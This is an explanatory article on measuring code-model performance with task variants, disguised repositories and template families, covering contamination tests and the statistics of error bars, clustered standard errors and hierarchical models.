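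Chen and colleagues broke down the extra actions of two models and found that 82% to 84% went into exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read files and searched for text, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash more often ran small pieces of code to see what they did. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the most, and its performance dropped the least. This may mean that persistence helps, but it was also the strongest model on the original tasks.

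In the Django task about `get_status_display()`, the agent submitted the same patch for both versions of the repository, but it took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised version. In the original, it searched the folder `django/db/models` for method names of this form and soon found the faulty code. In the disguised version, the folder was called `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models`, and the method names had the form `render_…_label`. There the agent listed files, searched the source and the tests, and built a small example to confirm what the code did. The limit was 250 actions, so the disguise may have made the agent fail other tasks by using up its remaining actions.

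New names can also make questions about code harder to answer. Chen and colleagues tested agents on 144 questions about three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about repositories. The full disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 65.71. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model needed 43% more actions.

### Why the drops differ so much

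A third study, *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), found even larger drops after changing repositories to make agents read more of them. It routed imports through a chain of four extra files, so that an import no longer showed directly which library it brought in. It renamed the file that needed repair and surrounded it with similar-looking files that the program never uses. It also moved constants out of the code into separate data files. Across eight models in mini-SWE agent, the average success rate on Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files each agent read rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

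| | Mahmud and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main changes | Statements inside files | Names of files, classes and functions | File locations, imports and constants |
| Usual names still lead to the right file | Yes, apart from decoys | No | Only through a new intermediate file |
| Tasks | 54 that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved | SWE-bench Verified, 500 or 300 tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
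| Drop (points) | Up to 6.7 | 6.0 to 14.4 | 12.0 to 26.6 |

The main difference between the studies seems to be whether an agent can still find the right file. Mahmud and colleagues targeted a median of about 7% of source lines and kept the names of files, classes and existing functions, so an agent can still find the file if it knows Django or searches for a name from the issue. In the other two studies, these shortcuts fail or lead to a decoy.

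The results of Chen and colleagues support this explanation. When they changed only the order of definitions or only the code near the bug, the six drops ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 points and averaged 2.0. Mahmud and colleagues found almost the same average drop with different models and mostly different tasks. Two related Qwen models can also be compared, since both ran in mini-SWE agent on tasks from Verified. Qwen3.6-27B lost 0.2 points when Mahmud and colleagues rewrote statements, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 14.4 in RepoMirage.

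Program size probably matters too. In the capture-the-flag experiment, renaming alone lowered success by only 0.7 points. An agent can read a short puzzle program in full whatever its parts are called, but in a large repository names are often the quickest way to find the relevant code.

Other differences between the studies prevent an exact comparison. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues used are smaller, cheaper versions, and two of them solved fewer than half of the original tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which had the largest drop, attempted only the tasks that models were most likely to remember. The RepoMirage changes preserve what the program does but are designed to make the repair take more work, so part of the drop on RepoMirage comes from the added difficulty. A person new to the project would also need longer to tell the real file from the fakes.

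### Older models and current ones

Stronger models have since overtaken those in all three studies. In an earlier SWE-bench Verified leaderboard chart that Willison reproduced, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8% and MiniMax M2.5 was third. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

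It is hard to predict from the older models whether these newer ones would lose less. In RepoMirage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16% of its original successes and the much weaker GPT-4.1 lost 53%, which suggests that robustness improves with ability. But Mahmud and colleagues measured their largest drop in Claude Opus 4.5, which had once led the leaderboard.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *SWE-Shift* (2026), which evaluated 17 coding-agent systems, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The evaluation saved each agent's work partway through a task, then continued it both in the unchanged repository and with a change that affected the task. Agents that succeeded in the unchanged repository often failed after the change. Because the change altered what the agent had to do, we cannot infer from these failures how the same models would handle an equivalent repository.

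## How precise is a score taken over a family of variants?

For each combination of model and temperature, Honarvar and colleagues collected 30,000 answers to Turbulence questions, all generated from 60 templates. That may be enough to estimate a model's score on those templates to within a fraction of a percentage point, but collecting more answers to them can't show whether another 60 templates would have been harder for the model.

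### Three sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator has F families, draws M random variants from each, and runs the model R times on every variant. Let y_fvr be 1 if run r on variant v of family f succeeds, and 0 if it fails. Each result is then a sum of four parts:

y_fvr = μ + a_f + b_fv + e_fvr

Here μ is the model's success rate over all families of this kind, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The other parts are deviations that average zero. a_f is how much easier or harder than average the model finds family f, b_fv is how far variant v departs from the rest of its family, and e_fvr is the luck of a single run. Each has its own variance:

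- σ_F² is the variance between families. It is large if a model handles palindromes well and grids badly.
- σ_V² is the variance between variants of the same family. It is zero if the model has the same chance on every variant.
- σ_R² is the variance between runs on the same variant. If the model solves a variant with probability p, this is p(1 − p), averaged over the variants. It is zero for a model that always gets the same result on the same variant.

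The score is the mean of all F × M × R results. It therefore contains the mean of F independent values of a_f, of FM values of b_fv, and of FMR values of e_fvr. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so

variance of the score = σ_F²/F + σ_V²/(FM) + σ_R²/(FMR).

The square root is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, adding variants shrinks the last two, and adding families shrinks all three.

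Because each result is 0 or 1, the three variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), but their proportions can differ greatly. *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with two reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When they had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, their scores varied less from question to question, but they were less consistent on each one.

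### 30,000 answers from 60 templates

Take a model with a mean of 0.84, close to GPT-4o's on Turbulence, and invented variances of σ_F² = 0.06, σ_V² = 0.03 and σ_R² = 0.0444. They add up to 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, as they must. With 60 families, 100 variants and 5 runs, the variance of the score is

0.06/60 + 0.03/6,000 + 0.0444/30,000 = 0.001 + 0.000005 + 0.0000015 ≈ 0.0010065.

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 90%. Treating all 30,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of √(0.1344/30,000), or 0.2 points, and an interval from 83.6% to 84.4%, which is 15 times too narrow. The 30,000 answers provide only about as much information as one answer to each of 134 unrelated questions.

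The table gives the standard error for other designs with the same variances.

| Families | Variants per family | Runs per variant | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 300 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 300 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 5 | 30,000 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 600 | 10 | 5 | 30,000 | 1.0 |

With 60 templates, increasing the number of answers from 60 to 30,000 removes about a third of the error in the score. A score based on one answer to each of 600 templates is more than twice as precise as a score based on 30,000 answers to those 60.

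Measurements on school mathematics problems give a similar result. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 templates with 20 variants each, in 15 languages. One model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points, and differences between templates accounted for 93% of that score's variance. The invented variances above would give 94% for 20 variants with one run each. Going from 10 to 20 variants per template reduced the standard error by 3%, and adding more variants could have reduced it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

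Variants still made the score more precise. With only the 100 original questions, the standard error was 3.35 points, and it would take about 213 such questions to match the precision of the 100 templates with their variants. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that their generator changes only names, values and surface details. If it changed the structure of the problems, variants of the same template would differ more, and each extra variant would add more information.

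### These families or all such families

The standard error of 3.2 points applies to a claim about all families of the same kind, and treats the 60 templates as a random sample of them. A narrower claim has a smaller standard error because some of the terms no longer apply.

| Claim about the model's success rate | Variances that count | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| On these 6,000 variants | σ_R² | 0.12 |
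| On all variants that the generator can draw from these 60 templates | σ_V² and σ_R² | 0.25 |
| On all families of this kind | σ_F², σ_V² and σ_R² | 3.2 |

NIST calls success on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and success on the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy". It compared 22 models on benchmarks that included GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

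In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how far off the usual calculation is for code. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

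Generalising to all such families requires assuming that the templates were drawn at random from a defined population, which they rarely are. Honarvar and colleagues wrote their own templates, while Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems and call it an idealisation to treat them as a random sample. The 3.2 points account for chance variation in which 60 templates were selected from a pool of similar ones, but not for any systematic difference between short list exercises and the rest of programming.

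Mahmud and colleagues chose the narrower kind of claim for their experiment with rewritten repositories. Their intervals account for random variation across runs and variants of the 54 tasks they selected, but not for the choice of tasks. Since three tasks produced about two thirds of the largest drop, a different selection could easily have given a different figure.

### Clustered standard errors

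An evaluator can get the right error bar without estimating the three variances. If all families are the same size, the evaluator can average the results within each family, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide it by √F. In the invented example, the family averages have a standard deviation of 0.246, and 0.246/√60 gives 3.2 points again.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a more general version, the clustered standard error, which also works when families differ in size:

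SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

SE is the ordinary standard error for n independent scores, s̄ is their mean, and s_ic is the i-th score in family c. The sum covers every pair of scores in the same family. Most of the products in the sum are positive, and the error grows, if variants of a family tend to succeed or fail together, but the products roughly cancel out if their results are unrelated.

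Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. If all ten versions of each question had always had the same result, the factor would have been √10, or 3.16. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05.

For families of equal size m, the clustered standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the ordinary one, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same family. MGSM's factor implies a ρ of about 0.28. With the same correlation, the factor for families of 100 would be 5.4, so the ordinary standard error understates the uncertainty more as an evaluator adds variants.

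A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both models attempt the same variants. The evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's within each family, then calculates the standard error of the mean of these differences. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the models' scores were uncorrelated across families, the difference would have a standard error of 4.5 points. If the correlation were 0.8, meaning that mostly the same families are hard for both models, the standard error would be 2.0 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this pairing and reports that it can reveal differences several times smaller.

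This helps explain why Enevoldsen and colleagues could rank models with few templates. Ten templates gave nearly the same order as all 100 (rank correlation 0.96), although each score had a standard error of 7.26 points. But their models ranged from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, so many of the gaps between their scores were wide. Zhou and colleagues also compared models on the same problems, but with 99 problems they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

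### Fresh variants or repeated runs?

Within one family, an evaluator with a fixed number of runs must decide how to spread them. Mahmud and colleagues work out the answer in an appendix. Let T be the total number of runs and K the number on each variant, so that there are T/K variants. The variance of the family's average is

σ_V²/(T/K) + σ_R²/T = (K × σ_V² + σ_R²)/T.

The luck of single runs averages out over all T runs, however the evaluator distributes them. Differences between variants average out only over the number of distinct variants. The variance therefore rises with K whenever variants differ at all, and one run on each fresh variant is best. With the invented variances and 20 runs, the options are:

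| Variants | Runs on each | Standard error for the family (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 17.9 |

With a single run per variant, a score of 84 out of 100 could mean an 84% chance of success on every variant, or certain success on 84 and certain failure on 16. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs, such as Turbulence's five per variant. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which replays recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, also reserves part of a fixed budget for repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the variances.

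Repeated runs are also unavoidable for the seed task, because there is only one. Mahmud and colleagues therefore repeated runs only on the original repository.

Repeated runs improve precision more when the model is more erratic. In the LeetCode experiment, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3. Repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures, because results would vary more between runs.

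Coding agents appear to be less predictable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used for each task, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a σ_R² of about 0.11, two and a half times the value in the invented example. The variances sum to at most 0.25, so for such an agent, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new tasks by at least a quarter.

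Cost can change the best design, because a new problem needs a text, tests and a reference solution, while another run needs only computing time. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a new problem costs as much as C answers, the best number of runs on their benchmark is about 0.53 × √C. For example, five runs are best when C is 88.

The same calculation works for templates. With one run per variant, the best number of variants per template is √(C × (σ_V² + σ_R²)/σ_F²), where C is now the cost of a template. For the invented variances, this is 11 if a template costs as much as 100 answers, and it reaches 100 only if writing and checking a template costs as much as about 8,000 answers.

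### What a family without failures proves

At temperature 0, GPT-4o answered every question correctly in 26 of the 60 Turbulence families. Its true failure rate on such a family may still be above zero, because the 100 variants are only a sample. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that 100 random variants all pass is (1 − q)^100, which is 5% when q is 2.95%. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

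Here n is the number of variants, not the number of answers. GPT-4o gave 500 correct answers in each of these families, but five answers to the same question are not independent, so 3/500, or 0.6%, would be too low a limit.

The limit also holds only for the generator that drew the variants. Suppose a template asks for a sum from index *p1* to index *p2*, and a model fails whenever *p1* is 0. A generator that picks *p1* uniformly from 0 to 999 draws a 0 once in a thousand variants on average, so the model's failure rate on that generator is 0.1%, and it would pass 100 variants in a row about 90% of the time. If another generator set *p1* to 0 in a tenth of its variants, the failure rate would be 10%, and the model would almost certainly fail at least one of 100 variants. The rule does not strictly apply to the Turbulence families that include hand-picked values.

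Mahmud and colleagues attach similar conditions to their own guarantees, which hold for one generator and a fixed set of tasks. These guarantees do not cover the worst possible variant or the code an agent may encounter in practice. The bounds are also loose with only 20 variants. An agent that solved all 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound that also works when some runs fail, allows up to 27%.

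### Scores that depend on the number of variants and runs

The more variants a family has, the less likely a model is to get them all right. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each variant would solve all 10 variants in a family 82% of the time (0.98^10), but all 100 in a larger family only 13% of the time (0.98^100). The table shows the model's expected score under three designs.

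| Score (%) | 10 variants, 1 run | 100 variants, 1 run | 100 variants, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Correctness potential | 98 | 98 | Almost 100 |
| Consistent correctness | 98 | 98 | 90 |
| Chance that the whole family is correct | 82 | 13 | 0.004 |

Only accuracy has the same expected value in every design. Turbulence would have fewer "perfect success" families if it used 200 variants per template, even if the models stayed the same. Such results are therefore comparable only if M and R are both the same.

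Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, as a pessimistic one. Consistent correctness estimates pass^k with k = R, averaged over variants.

### Hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors give one margin of error for the overall score. An evaluator who also wants to estimate the code model's success rate on each family, even if there are only a few variants in each, can fit a hierarchical model. It estimates the rates for all families together, assuming they come from a common distribution.

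The main effect is partial pooling, which moves each family's estimate towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the family has less data. A simplified version for M variants with one run each is

estimate = w × family average + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = σ_F²/(σ_F² + (σ_V² + σ_R²)/M).

With the invented variances and five variants per family, w is 0.80. A family with two correct answers out of five gets an estimate of 49% instead of 40%, and one with five out of five gets 97% instead of 100%. With 100 variants, w is 0.99 and the adjustment hardly changes the estimate.

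*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The software works with the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every estimated success rate between 0% and 100%, and it can include more levels, such as runs within questions within subject areas. It is intended for evaluations with very little data, since a single task for an advanced agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

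One of their examples shows that the overall mean depends on how an evaluator weights the groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all questions gives 78%, because most are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall level halfway between the two groups. Neither weighting is inherently correct. If some templates have 100 variants and others have ten, the evaluator must decide whether to give equal weight to each template or to each variant.

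*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with resampling whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped varied a quarter as much with the amount of data as the resampling estimates did. But hierarchical models need more assumptions. With few families, the result depends heavily on the assumed spread between them, and Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what the assumptions imply before fitting the model.

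### Methods from educational testing

Exam designers faced these problems long before code models existed. They plan tests using generalizability theory, a framework for estimating how well a score would generalize to other conditions that the tester considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models that grade texts, describes two steps. A "G-study" estimates the variance from each source, and a "D-study" uses these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be, as the earlier table does for 60 and 600 families.

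The theory also covers conditions that stay the same throughout an evaluation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. If that judge favours one system, adding questions does not change the advantage. The formula for families has no term for this kind of error. An agent's score may depend on the scaffold, as the experiments with rewritten repositories suggest, and testing more families in the same scaffold would not reveal this dependence.

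Exam designers also generate questions from templates, which they call item models, to save on writing and to make leaked answers less useful. Each student may then get a different version, so it matters whether the versions are equally hard. Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, dropped the assumption that they are. Glas (2005), in *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, sums up their model. A student of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

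c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger students, and c is the chance of guessing right. Every version has its own a, b and c, drawn from a normal distribution that belongs to its family. With a = 1 and no guessing, a student of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a version of difficulty 0, but 82% if the difficulty is −0.5 and 62% if it is 0.5.

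In *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003) averaged over the versions of a question to get the probability that a student of a given ability correctly answers a random question from the family. A code model's accuracy on a template family estimates the same kind of probability for that one model.

An exam has thousands of students who each see one version, while a code benchmark has perhaps 20 models that can each attempt every version many times. The repeated attempts make it easy to find the variants on which a particular model fails, but with so few models it is harder to tell whether those variants are difficult in general.

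Sinharay and Johnson (2005), in *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, developed statistical checks of whether questions from the same template are interchangeable. Honarvar and colleagues had enough data, with 22 models and 100 variants per family, to test their assumption that variants of a template are equally hard.

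## Why do scores fall on variants?

A lower score on variants has at least four possible explanations: the model remembered the original task, the variants are harder, the variants or their oracles are faulty, or the drop is due to chance. More than one may apply. The original score overstates the model's ability if the model remembered the task, and the variant score understates it if the variants are faulty, but both scores may be right if the variants are harder.

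| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembered the original | It recalls the fix without seeing the code, or the drop disappears on tasks newer than the model | The same changes cause an equal drop on newer tasks |
| The variant is harder | Among the variants alone, success falls as some feature grows, such as the size of the numbers | People and models new to both versions do equally well on each |
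| The variant or its oracle is faulty | Careful programmers fail too, and repairing the fault removes the drop | Someone who has seen only the variant can solve it and pass |
| The drop is chance | It disappears with new runs and fresh variants | It recurs at about the same size |

Chance should raise scores as often as it lowers them, but it can consistently lower them if the evaluator keeps only tasks that the model has already solved. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. An evaluator tries each task once and keeps the 80 or so that the model solved, so the score on these originals is 100%. The model will score about 80% on equally hard variants. It would also score about 80% if the originals were run again, so rerunning them reveals the problem. Mahmud and colleagues selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, but avoided this error by running each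 original again.

Memory and difficulty are harder to separate because both lower the score on variants of old tasks. One solution is to make the same changes to tasks that are too new for the model to have seen. If O is the success rate on the originals and V the rate on the variants, then

effect of memory ≈ (O_old − V_old) − (O_new − V_new).

In a hypothetical example, a model's score falls from 60% on old tasks to 48% on their variants, and from 50% to 46% on new tasks. Difficulty then accounts for 4 points of the 12-point drop on old tasks, and memory for the other 8. This assumes that the changes would also lower the score on old tasks by 4 points if the model had no memory of them.

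### Are variants of a template equally hard?

Honarvar and colleagues reason that the variants of a Turbulence template should be equally hard because they differ only in their values. One of their own templates is a counterexample. It asks for a function that takes a set and returns the number of its subsets of size *p*. When *p* was above 60, most models wrote programs that needed too much time or memory. For *p* = 90, GPT-4o's program included this expression:

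```python
len(list(combinations(elements, 90)))
```

It builds every subset of 90 elements, stores them all and then counts them. Python can also calculate the number directly:

```python
math.comb(len(elements), 90)
```

A set of 100 elements has 4,950 subsets of size 2, which a computer can list almost instantly, but about 17 trillion of size 90. Listing every subset therefore works for small values of *p* but is impractical for many large ones. The difficulty also depends on the test inputs. A set of 92 elements has only 4,186 subsets of size 90, so GPT-4o's method would work if the oracle used sets with only slightly more than *p* elements.

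In 37 of the 44 combinations of model and temperature, the model solved some variants of this template but failed at least one in all five attempts. A model that listed the subsets for every *p* would get this result without changing its method. The failures still reveal a weakness, which is a poor choice of algorithm that the tests expose only when *p* is large. A programmer who knew the formula would write a program that works for every value.

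The Turbulence results could show how common such cases are. If all variants in a family were equally hard, different models would tend to fail on different ones. Two models that each fail 10 of 100 variants would share one failure on average. If they shared eight, those eight variants would probably be harder or have faulty tests, although models with similar training can also have the same weaknesses. A programmer could check for faults by solving those variants by hand.

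Difficulty can also depend on the limits set for a run. In the capture-the-flag study, nearly all the failed runs ended because they reached the token limit.

### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its drop

The best-known dispute about falling scores comes from school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the public benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants from each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models, all now long out of date. Most models scored higher on the 100 originals than they did on average on the variants, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

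Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* that the paper had not tested whether the drops could be due to chance. The machine learning conference ICLR later published their critique. They pointed out that a score based on 100 original questions is imprecise. Llama3-8B-Instruct solved 74 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants ranged from roughly 69% to 81%, all within that interval.

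Ivanova and colleagues tested 25 models separately and found a significant difference for only four. Three did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. There was some evidence of a drop across models. Related models tend to have similar results, so counting all 25 would exaggerate that evidence. They therefore ran two tests with one model from each of seven families, using the largest models in the first and the smallest in the second. The one-sided p-values for a drop were 0.023 and 0.039 respectively, which they considered weak evidence.

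*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants, which the earlier analysis could not do because it lacked results for individual questions. This comparison is more sensitive because it allows for some templates being harder than others. It found significant changes in 8 of the 20 models, while chance alone should produce about one at the 5% level. Chance could therefore explain most of the individual drops, but not all of them.

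#### Larger numbers

The variants were also harder in a way Mirzadeh and colleagues had not accounted for. In one question, a child has some building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The model has to find the number of balls. Ivanova and colleagues compared the original numbers with the ranges in the template.

| Quantity | Original | Range in the template |
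|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |

This template can never produce the original question, because the smallest answer it allows is 85. To estimate the effect of the larger numbers, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in plain addition. They treated the toy problem as three such operations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three right with the template's numbers was

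0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 0.82.

With smaller ranges that included the original numbers, it was about 0.87. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop on the benchmark, from 88.0% to 82.1%. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gave a difference of only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, so they show that arithmetic could explain much of a drop, but not that it did across the benchmark.

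Długosz and colleagues checked the whole benchmark and found that the variants did contain larger numbers overall. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load,

γ = Σ log₁₀ |n|,

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits, and a 0 counts as 1. The original toy question has the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, so γ is about 5.1. A variant with 64, 35, 47 and 266 has a γ of about 7.4.

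After Długosz and colleagues allowed for γ, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This does not prove that larger numbers caused those four changes, because an effect can also lose significance when its estimate becomes less precise. A second experiment provides more direct evidence. When the models answered with a Python function, so that Python did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. The change in score for the small model phi-2 was also no longer significant, although it had remained so when they only reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

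Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, fit the memory explanation better. Their scores changed significantly only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers explained little of the change. Długosz and colleagues attribute this pattern to what the models learnt from training data but concede that extreme sensitivity to the format could produce it too.

#### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

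Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a set of variants with an added statement meant to be irrelevant. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did worse on this set by a statistically significant margin. But some of the statements could reasonably affect the answer. If a question asks how many apples a family can eat and mentions that three are badly bruised, a reader might subtract the three.

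*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with models from 2026. It found a much smaller effect after removing the variants in which the added statement might matter. For these models, most of the apparent failures were reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

### A control with 19 successes

Chen and colleagues used newer tasks to check whether SchrodingerRepo, their method of disguising repositories, makes tasks harder. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. All 110 tasks date from after the model's release. The table compares these results with the model's results on SWE-bench Verified.

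| | Verified, original | Verified, disguised | Newer tasks, original | Newer tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 46.8 | 35.6 | 17.27 | 17.27 |
| Actions per task | 11.3 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Input tokens per task | 66,000 | 234,000 | 144,000 | 175,000 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues and does not make the tasks harder to solve. The success rates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. A rate of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110, so with one run per task its standard error is

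√(0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 3.6 points.

If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score, or 5.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 10 points on either side of zero.

On Verified, the model solved 24% fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would lower the score from 17.3% to 13.1%. The control could easily have failed to detect a drop of about 4 points, so a result of no change would not be surprising even if the disguise made new tasks just as much harder as old ones.

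Both sets of runs used the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise. If *k* tasks passed in one version and failed in the other, the standard error of the difference would be √*k*/110. With ten such tasks, the 95% margin of error would be 5.6 points, still more than the expected drop. It would be below 4.1 points if *k* were four or less. Chen and colleagues report the two totals but not how many tasks changed.

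With independent runs and the same success rate, the control would need about 640 tasks to reduce the margin of error to the size of the expected drop. A stronger model would need fewer tasks. If a model solved 70% of 110 new tasks, a proportional loss of 24% would lower its score by about 17 points, compared with a margin of error of 12 points.

The amount of work the agent does provides better evidence for familiarity. The disguise increased the number of actions by 76% and input tokens by 255% on Verified, but by only 8% and 22% on the newer tasks. Among the newer tasks, Chen and colleagues saw larger increases on those from widely used, long-standing projects. This suggests that familiar names help an agent navigate a repository. Some of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the tasks, though, because the benchmarks contain different projects and the agent already needed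 more actions for the newer tasks before the disguise.

A control with new tasks rules out memorization of the particular fix, but not familiarity with the code around it, because a task from 2026 may come from a project that appears many times in the model's training data.

### Testing memory directly

An evaluator can check whether a model remembers a fix by asking about the task without showing the code. In 2026, OpenAI explained why it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified, and Chen and colleagues followed up with such a test. They split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and showed the model one more piece in each round. The model also had the task's identifier, but not the repository, the reference patch or the tests. Human experts compared its answers with the hidden material and looked for details that the prompt had not yet revealed.

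The study distinguished three levels of recall: the affected files or functions, the idea behind the fix, and the patch or tests. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%.

The most detailed level, reproducing the exact lines of a patch, is the most convincing evidence of memorization. A model that knows Django might guess the right file from half an issue without having seen the fix, as an experienced Django developer might, but it is much less likely to guess the exact lines. Repeating the procedure on tasks newer than the model would show how often a good guess is mistaken for memorization.

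Recall alone does not prove that memory raised the score, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. A stronger test would check whether disguising the tasks lowers the same model's score more on tasks it could recall than on tasks it couldn't. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only tasks with strong signs of leakage, so its large drop fits the memory explanation, but the drop may come from the model instead of the tasks.

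### Do fresh variants protect a benchmark from contamination?

Fresh variants work best against memorised answers, but they are less effective when the variant has the same answer as the original. In the Django example from SchrodingerRepo, the agent submitted the same patch for the original and the disguised repository. An agent that remembered the idea behind the fix could apply it once it found the right place in the disguised code.

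A published set of variants can also enter training data. Chen and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that change each task once and then keep the new version. SchrodingerRepo instead uses a random seed to disguise the repository when the agent starts work, and another seed gives different names and a different order. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the same disguised repository before, although it may well have seen the original.

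New tasks protect better against memorised fixes, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding them. But new tasks are scarce, and Chen and colleagues note that such collections cover fewer kinds of problem. Having fewer tasks also makes scores less precise, as the control with 110 tasks shows. A task is no longer new to models trained after its publication, so evaluators need new tasks for each generation of models.

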